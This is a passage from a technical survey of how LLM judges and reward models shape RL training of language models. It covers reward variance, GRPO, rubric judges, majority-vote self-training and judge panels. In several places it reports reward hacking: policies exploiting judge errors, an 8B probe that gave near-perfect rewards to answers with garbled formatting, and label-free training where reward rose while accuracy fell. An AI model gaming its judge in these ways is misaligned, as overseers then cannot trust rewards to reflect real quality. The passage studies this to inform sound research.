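Several experiments report that a more accurate judge trained a worse policy, which seems to contradict the idea that judge reliability limits training. Some of them do show this, mostly in short runs or with few judges. In others, either the more accurate judge trained the better policy, or nobody had established which judge was more accurate.

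### Two judges and four answers

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, equally often, and their true quality is 3, 2, 1 and 0. Judge 1 ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Judge 2 spreads its scores widely but puts B and C in the wrong order, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%.

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1's score | Judge 2's score | GRPO advantage, Judge 1 | GRPO advantage, Judge 2 |
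|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.53 | 0.9 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.52 | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.51 | 0.6 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Judge 2's reward variance is 0.1125, 900 times Judge 1's 0.000125. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, an answer gains or loses probability according to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, average quality at first rises 24 times as fast with Judge 2, despite its mistake.

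With a KL penalty, this difference in speed becomes a difference in the final result. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer A 29% of the time with Judge 1, the perfect judge, and 95% of the time with Judge 2, the flawed one. Average quality rises from 1.5 to only 1.62 with Judge 1, but to 2.90 with Judge 2. Dividing β by 30 for Judge 1 would raise its average quality to 2.95, slightly above Judge 2's 2.90, because Judge 1 ranks the answers better.

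### Why small gaps slow training

Razin and colleagues prove a general limit on this speed. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured on the starting policy's answers. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the training reward. If the variance falls by a factor of eight, the minimum time doubles. In the example above, the minimum is about 9.7 times as long for Judge 1 as for Judge 2.

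The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly after the first few steps, and the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region where it started.

They also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others and ranks the rest backwards. Training quickly makes the policy give the good answer more often, and the order of the others hardly matters.

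A third result is that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose one reward model gives a score of 1 to one excellent answer and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for a different excellent answer. Each is useful only to a policy that sometimes writes the answer it rewards. For any other policy, nearly every score is −1 and training barely changes the policy.

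The theorems assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. The second and third also assume that each answer has its own parameter, as in the example. The argument applies only to training. When a developer picks the best of several sampled answers, the size of the gaps doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice.

### What GRPO repairs

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of Judge 1's handicap. As the table shows, the two judges' advantages then match for A and D and differ only for B and C, where Judge 1 is right. Average quality at first rises 25% faster with Judge 1, so the more accurate judge is now the better one.

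This repair works only if Judge 1's scores preserve the small gaps between answers. If Judge 1 rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four answers would get 0.5 and GRPO would have no gaps to enlarge. The same rounding would not change Judge 2's scores.

Division also enlarges noise. Suppose each judge's scores vary randomly from call to call, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Judge 1 would then put two neighbouring answers in the wrong order 36% of the time, while Judge 2 would almost never change its ranking. Razin and colleagues similarly point out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant would amplify noise in the estimated gradient. In their preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the results.

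### Testing the theory on reward models

Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to define true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how much of the data came from the policy's own answers. They also built a sixth that was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts.

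Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the reference score much more slowly than training with any of the other five, which were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of those five even worked better than training directly on the reference score. The reference score had a variance of 0.256, compared with up to 0.630 for the trained models.

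The sixth model is deliberately extreme because it gives almost no usable signal on half the prompts. The researchers also used RLOO, which compares an answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by their spread. GRPO does divide by the spread of each prompt's scores, which would probably undo most of the shrinkage, so this result may not carry over to it.

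The link between variance and real improvement was also weaker in later experiments. The table shows how closely each property of the six reward models correlated with the gain in the reference score after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
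| Pythia-1B, different reference model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The low correlations for accuracy are weak evidence about ordinary judges, because each row has only six reward models and one of them was built to be accurate and slow. The last column, which combines variance and accuracy, is more informative. The combination tracked improvement better than either measure alone in every experiment, though only slightly better in the final one. Razin and colleagues suggest that the gain there was small because those reward models had similar variances.

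They then trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. The table gives the gain in the reference score for three of the policies.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
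| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model produced the largest real gain for each policy, and the one with the highest RewardBench score did so only once. High variance did not guarantee success either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate on their answers and never produced the largest real gain.

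Under GRPO, the four reward models did about equally well on Llama-3.2-1B, with gains between 0.274 and 0.290. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B did clearly better than the others, though it had the lowest variance of the four. These results fit the view that GRPO makes the size of the gaps between rewards less important.

### The accuracy paradox of 2024

Razin and colleagues were partly trying to explain earlier results such as those in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained T5 models, a family of language models from 2020, to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models as judges of relevance, factuality or completeness. For each quality, the best models were trained with moderately accurate judges rather than the most accurate ones.

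The evidence for this paradox is weak. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by training the judges for different numbers of steps, so the more accurate judges may have differed in other ways. The reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best judges used in training. All the results come from one dataset.

Reward variance does not consistently explain the pattern. On relevance and completeness, the judge that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate judge, but on factuality its rewards were less variable.

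### Ratings instead of true or false

In a more recent experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept each judge the same but changed the form of its verdict, having it either mark a rubric criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10.

True-or-false verdicts often produce ties. A rubric with three equally weighted criteria allows only four different totals, so eight answers must include at least four tied pairs. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 allows 31 totals. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the *tie rate*, the share of pairs in a group with identical rewards. In their example of six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 54%. They also measure the share of uniform groups, in which all rewards are equal.

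Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of uniform groups in seven. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since a format with no real advantage would do at least that well about 23% of the time. The advantage depended on the judge, as ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but in three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

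When GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Yet it usually trained a better policy, which makes this one of the clearest counterexamples to the idea that only accuracy matters. The gains were small, mostly below 0.02, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of research questions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having to convert ratings before comparing them with true-or-false labels.

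The improvement may not come only from having fewer ties. Ratings were also more stable in seven of eight settings, both when the judge repeated a judgment and when it was told to be stricter or more lenient.

In the rest of the study, more accurate judges usually trained better policies. Compared with judges that checked each criterion separately, judges that checked a whole rubric in one call were less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced more ties in seven. Policies trained with the whole-rubric judges won only 6 of 16 comparisons against policies trained with the separate-criterion judges. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and policies trained with them had the best or joint-best score in 12 of 16 cases.

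### A small judge that beat a larger one

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge was also more accurate, so this is not another case of a less accurate judge training a better policy.

The larger judge wrote out its verdict. The smaller one was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The researchers trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts and left the language model unchanged. On a fixed set of answers, the probe scored 0.835 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect, and the larger judge scored 0.609. In this comparison, a judge's size was a poor guide to its accuracy.

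The probes built on larger models are the real challenge to accuracy.

| Training judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Final policy score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

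The 8B probe was the most accurate judge and trained the worst policy. All the policies improved on the starting score of 0.232, but the confidence intervals overlap. Each score comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the exact order of the judges is uncertain.

The researchers suggest that the larger probes' rewards varied too little for GRPO to use. They examined eight groups of four answers per judge from late in training. The 8B probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95. The typical standard deviation within a group was 0.0005 for the 8B probe and 0.032 for the 1.7B probe.

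The policy trained on the 8B probe's rewards may instead have learned to write answers that the probe wrongly accepted. The lack of variation in those rewards would then be a result of reward hacking, not the cause of the poor policy. The probe's average reward was 1.000, but GPT-4o gave the finished policy only 0.506 on the test prompts. One of the policy's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Variation alone can't explain the ranking, because the judge with written verdicts had the most variation, at 0.102, and did not train the best policy.

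GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and graded the finished policies. This gives the probes an advantage over the judge that writes out its verdicts, which had not learned to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained model on 6. This suggests that training helped, but the team did not run the same test on policies trained with different judges.

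### Correct verdicts that teach nothing

A judge can be right about every answer and still give a policy nothing to learn from. *QUBRIC* describes this happening when a language model narrows a broad question by adding a reference to a specific document. One user's question about safe testosterone levels became a question about the upper limit in a 2018 guideline. The rubric then required the exact figure, all four sampled answers failed, and none of the six criteria separated them. When the researchers instead rewrote the question as a case for a sports doctor to assess, 10 of 13 criteria separated the answers.

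*QUBRIC* trains only on questions and rubrics that the starting policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time. Removing this filter while keeping the same judge lowered the trained policy's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard from 76.5 to 69.7. A judge's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the prompts suit the policy. Questions that separate a weak policy's good answers from its bad ones may not separate a strong policy's answers, because all of them pass.

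The researchers also repeated training with three different judges, keeping the questions and rubrics fixed.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three policies were close, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also graded the results, did not favour the one it had trained. This does not show that a less accurate judge is just as good, because two of the judges had similar accuracy and the researchers did not report the third's. In a check of 100 verdicts against human labels, Qwen3-235B agreed 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 81%, but 16 of Qwen's 17 errors were wrong acceptances, while 18 of Claude's 19 were wrong rejections.

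The rubrics may have made the choice of judge less important. *QUBRIC* writes criteria that contain the facts to look for, so the judge needs less knowledge of its own. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more often on these criteria than on criteria such as whether an explanation was scientifically accurate. Training also lasted only 60 steps, which left the policy little time to find and exploit Qwen's greater leniency.

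### Checklists against highly ranked reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared judges for DPO. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate two answers to each of many real user requests, then had different judges choose the better answer. One judge was a 72-billion-parameter model that scored each answer against a checklist written for that request, with small programs helping to check requirements such as word counts. Others included two reward models that ranked fourth and 24th on RewardBench in July 2025.

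| Judge used to choose the winners | IFEval (strict, all instructions met) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, ranked 4th | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM, ranked 24th | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| 72B model without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| 72B model with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Both tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as format, and InFoBench covers more open-ended requirements. Checklists were the only feedback that improved the average result on all five benchmarks in the study. Skywork, the higher-ranked reward model, did worse than ArmoRM on both IFEval and InFoBench. But it clearly beat the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

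Reward variance can't explain these results the way it explains slow policy gradient training, because DPO uses only the label that says which answer won. The size of the gap between the two answers' scores matters only when developers choose which pairs to keep. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps for both the reward models and the checklists.

More likely, the judges measured different things. The checklists checked whether an answer met the user's specific requirements, as IFEval and InfoBench do. RewardBench mixes many kinds of preference, so a high rank there may reflect qualities that those two benchmarks don't measure. A reward model that is accurate about general preferences can still misjudge the skill a developer wants to improve.

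### What accuracy still decides

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, less accurate reward models raised the reference score faster at first, but the score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors. With more accurate reward models, the policy also reached a given level of quality while moving less from its starting point. A developer limited to a short run may do better with a judge that separates answers widely, but a long run gives the policy more time to exploit that judge's errors.

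The counterexamples narrow the central claim but don't refute it. Training is limited by how well the judge separates and orders the answers that a particular policy writes to the training prompts. Accuracy on a fixed test set measures only the ordering, and usually on other models' answers. Even the best probe in the rubric experiment did worse when the researchers added answers from two unfamiliar models, with one version's macro-F1 falling from 0.835 on the original test to 0.741.

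## Can a model surpass the judge that trains it?

A model can become better at a task than the judge that trained it. The judge only has to tell the model's better answers from its worse ones, and it can often do so for answers it couldn't have written. The judge's reliability limits further improvement once it can't detect most of the model's remaining mistakes.

### Checking can be easier than solving

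A model can surpass the judge that trains it when answers are easier to check than to produce, as with a sudoku. Suppose a policy solves 10% of a set of problems, and a judge that can solve none of them accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. About 68% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, so training on them can make the policy far better than the judge at solving these problems.

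He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used models' own verdicts as the reward for training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote expressions and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether they reached the target. Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved more with this reward than with one based on their own confidence. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting the verifier. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. A version of the smaller model that could already follow instructions started above 60% and ended above 80%.

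Countdown is an easy case because checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. Judging whether a legal argument is sound may take most of the knowledge needed to write it.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A judge that is no better at checking answers than at producing them can still train a model that surpasses it if its mistakes are random, because they then average out over many labels.

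Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

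The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor.

On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, but only with an extra loss term that let GPT-4 stay confident when it disagreed with a label. The results were worst for the reward models behind ChatGPT, the setting closest to preference-based training. There, ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model trained on ground-truth labels.

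A later study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that the student gains more when it and the supervisor make different mistakes. It also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve, which would shrink these gains.

In these experiments the student learned from fixed labels, so it could not influence which mistakes they contained. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can influence the judge's mistakes because it writes the answers the judge evaluates.

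### Two weak answers and a direction

A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but both can be worse than what the policy already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested how much a model can improve from such comparisons. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, that had not yet had preference training. They used DPO to train it on pairs of answers, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and the other from an even smaller model. They always labelled the larger model's answer the winner, without having a judge read either one.

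Tülu performed about as well when weaker models wrote the preferred answers as it did with its official preference training, which used much stronger models to write them. When Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the preferred answers, Tülu's average score was 0.4 points higher than with the official data. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote them, Tülu's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose by 5.5 points, even though that Llama model does worse than Tülu on GSM8K.

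Imitating the winning responses would have made Tülu more like a weaker model. DPO instead raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones, so it reinforces whatever distinguishes them. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers show their working, a policy that already shows its working 80% of the time can still learn to do so more often.

The same mechanism would teach the policy to write longer responses if the preferred responses were longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used a fixed set of pairs, which gave the policy little opportunity to exploit such a difference. Its result supports the idea that a model can improve by learning from a weak source of comparisons, but doesn't show that the gains would continue through long training against a weak judge.

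### Voting on its own answers

Some methods use no outside judge. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common final answer as the label, and used GRPO to reward answers that matched it. They trained on the test questions without the correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
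| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. On every benchmark, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. The policy had thus surpassed its initial judge. The judge had also improved, because majority votes become more accurate when the answers being counted do.

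Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers cleanly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty probably wasn't the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 while accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen MATH-500 and AIME 2024 problems in earlier training.

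### How 37% of labels gave 92% of rewards

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority answers, which served as labels, were right, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 even though the label is also wrong, because the two differ. The untrained model's wrong answers varied widely, and the most common answer to a question made up only 16.6% of all its answers on average.

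If a model answers two questions 100 times each, the most common answer to each question can serve as its label, and answers that match the label are rewarded. On the first question, the most common answer is right, so every reward is correct. On the second, 10 answers agree on a wrong result, 3 are right, and the other 87 are wrong and all different. This rule gives the wrong reward to the 10 and the 3, but it correctly gives 0 to the other 87. Across both questions, 93.5% of the rewards are correct even though only half the labels are.

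The 93.5% figure overstates how useful the vote is. On the second question, the vote accepts none of the right answers and about 10% of the wrong ones, so Youden's J is −0.10. Because J is negative, training on that question alone moves the policy away from the right answer.

The model can still improve overall if what it learns on questions where the majority is right carries over to questions where the majority is wrong. Wrong majority answers usually differ from question to question, so the updates they produce have less in common than those from right answers. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that wrong answers spread much less when each problem has a different wrong answer.

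### When the popular answer is wrong

Voting reinforces whichever answer the policy already gives most often. If each round of training with a KL penalty ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on always giving the majority answer, as long as that answer doesn't change. If a policy gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35%, enough training brings the wrong answer's share close to 100%.

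Drawing more answers doesn't always correct a wrong majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a wrong majority caused by an unlucky sample from one that reflects the policy's true preference. Drawing 1,000 answers instead of 8 makes an unlucky sample much less likely, but if the policy prefers a wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely to win the vote.

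*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leader has recently changed. Frequent changes can reveal an unstable label, but by these measures a wrong answer with a large, steady lead would look the same as a right one.

He et al. tested self-generated rewards in longer runs, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the training reward kept rising while the accuracy of both the rewards and the policy fell. The researchers varied temperature, batch size, KL penalty and the number of samples, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

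Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, in ways that depended on the formula. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict.

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one run, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was right, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. The labels can't have taught the model correct mathematics, so at least in this run the gain came from something more general, such as more consistent answers.

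An average success rate can conceal losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved during label-free training and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while the success rate on first attempts held steady or rose.

### Mistakes that are harder to catch

A separate judge avoids the feedback loop of self-voting, but its error rates can worsen as the policy improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve 2,347 mathematics problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. To make the comparison fairer, they used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong when measuring how often a judge caught wrong answers.

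Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges, and also for questions of knowledge and verbal reasoning. Judges recognised most right answers from every model, and slightly more from stronger models.

If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers in both cases, its J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. When the policy is correct half the time, 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct at the first false positive rate and 53% at the second.

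Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that looks for inconsistency will catch the first kind of error but miss the second.

A better judge didn't help much with strong models' answers. Zhou and colleagues filtered solutions with GPT-4o and with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. For strong models, filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 points, and the two judges performed similarly. Filtering helped weaker models more. On a set of moderately easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

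These results compare different models at one moment. Nobody in the study trained a policy against the judges, so the results don't show that a single policy's mistakes become this much harder to catch during training. A policy's mistakes might become harder to catch sooner under training, because the policy is rewarded for the ones the judge misses.

### Right answers marked wrong

Answer keys have a similar problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. Most were new variants of published calculations, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search.

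Chandra and colleagues first gave the model a lower score, marking several more of its answers wrong. They then looked closer and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right. If a developer had trained a model on the original answer key, GRPO would have penalised those right answers.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 2% of questions. For a model that is right half the time, about 2% of the answers marked wrong are right. For a model that is right 96% of the time, about a third are. The share rises because the better model makes far fewer real mistakes. Key errors might also explain part of the fall that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a judge that accepts a right answer looks too lenient when the key marks that answer wrong.

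The physicists found their errors by investigating disagreements with a strong model. This method would miss any question on which the model and the key made the same mistake.

### How many trusted labels does evaluation need?

If a model may be better than its judge, a developer needs another way to tell how good it is. One option, called *debiasing*, is to have the judge mark many answers, have experts mark a small sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge's average.

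Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that no debiasing method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

With the standard correction, if the judge's verdicts cost nothing, the share of expert labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. For example, suppose the model is right on 90% of questions, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are wrong rejections, ρ² is 0.44, and the developer needs 56 expert labels instead of 100. If half the mistakes are wrong acceptances, ρ² is 0.20, and the developer needs 80.

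The theorem assumes that the goal is to estimate the model's performance without bias and that the judge is no more accurate than the model. The second assumption can fail when checking an answer is easier than writing one, because the judge may then grade answers more accurately than the model writes them. The theorem covers only evaluation, so it doesn't mean that training needs half as many labels as questions.

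### Reference answers and a few trusted labels

A policy can surpass its judge when training uses outside information, such as reference answers. A reference answer turns a hard judgment into a comparison, and Qwen3-4B was much less accurate on VerifyBench without one. References also help when a model writes the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubrics came from reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't. Any errors in the reference answers remain, though.

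In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the outside information. In another study in the survey, researchers required a formal Lean proof before trusting a majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers.

Tools can help even when most of the answers they approve are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and how checking answers with a tool can overturn it. In a separate study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were right. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse.

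A small number of trusted labels can also prevent a collapse, depending on which problems the developer labels. In one experiment in the survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. This is likely because a label changes nothing on a problem where the majority is already right. Noise-corrected losses can't replace these labels, because such losses are designed for a judge whose mistakes are random.

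### Retraining the judge on new answers

Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this helps. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of difficult mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer written by the same model. They trained judges from three base models with three methods each, which gave nine comparisons.

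Judges trained on the weak group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's. Training judges on the strong group's answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges remained usable on the weak group's answers, where they scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on that group.

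Retraining helped in all nine comparisons, but Singh and colleagues knew which answers were right. A developer whose policy has overtaken the available graders would need another source of correct labels. If the old judge labels the new answers, the retrained judge will learn to miss the same errors. The experiment also used a fixed collection of answers, so it doesn't show how often a developer would need to retrain a judge against a policy that is learning to exploit it.

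### Nine judges, two votes

Combining several judges should help if they make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. When their mistakes overlap, the panel carries less information. A formula from survey statistics gives its size in independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine independent judges if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1.

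*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the panel gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give less than 2.6.

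| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to 94%. The panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, so the problem extends beyond classifying sentences.

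Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a sizeable minority of people also accept. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the overlap, since adjusting for it accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap on MNLI.

Amazon researchers benefited more from a panel with a similar amount of overlap. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product details such as colour and material. The 21 judges carried only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, because the researchers accepted most of those labels without human review on the basis that the panel agreed with them. An expert who audited 400 such cases overturned 3%.

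A panel can be less accurate than its best member if that member is much more accurate than the others, as on SNLI, and the effective-votes formula doesn't account for this. Scarinci and colleagues also found that using several models helped more than using several prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

The mistakes that all the judges share matter most for training, because a policy whose outputs trigger them gets the full reward from every judge. Requiring unanimity removes many false positives but not the shared ones. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

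## Which statistics describe a judge's reliability?

"Reliable" can mean three things, and each needs its own measurement. A judge is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same answer again. It is *valid* if its verdicts are right. It is *unbiased* if its verdicts don't depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first.

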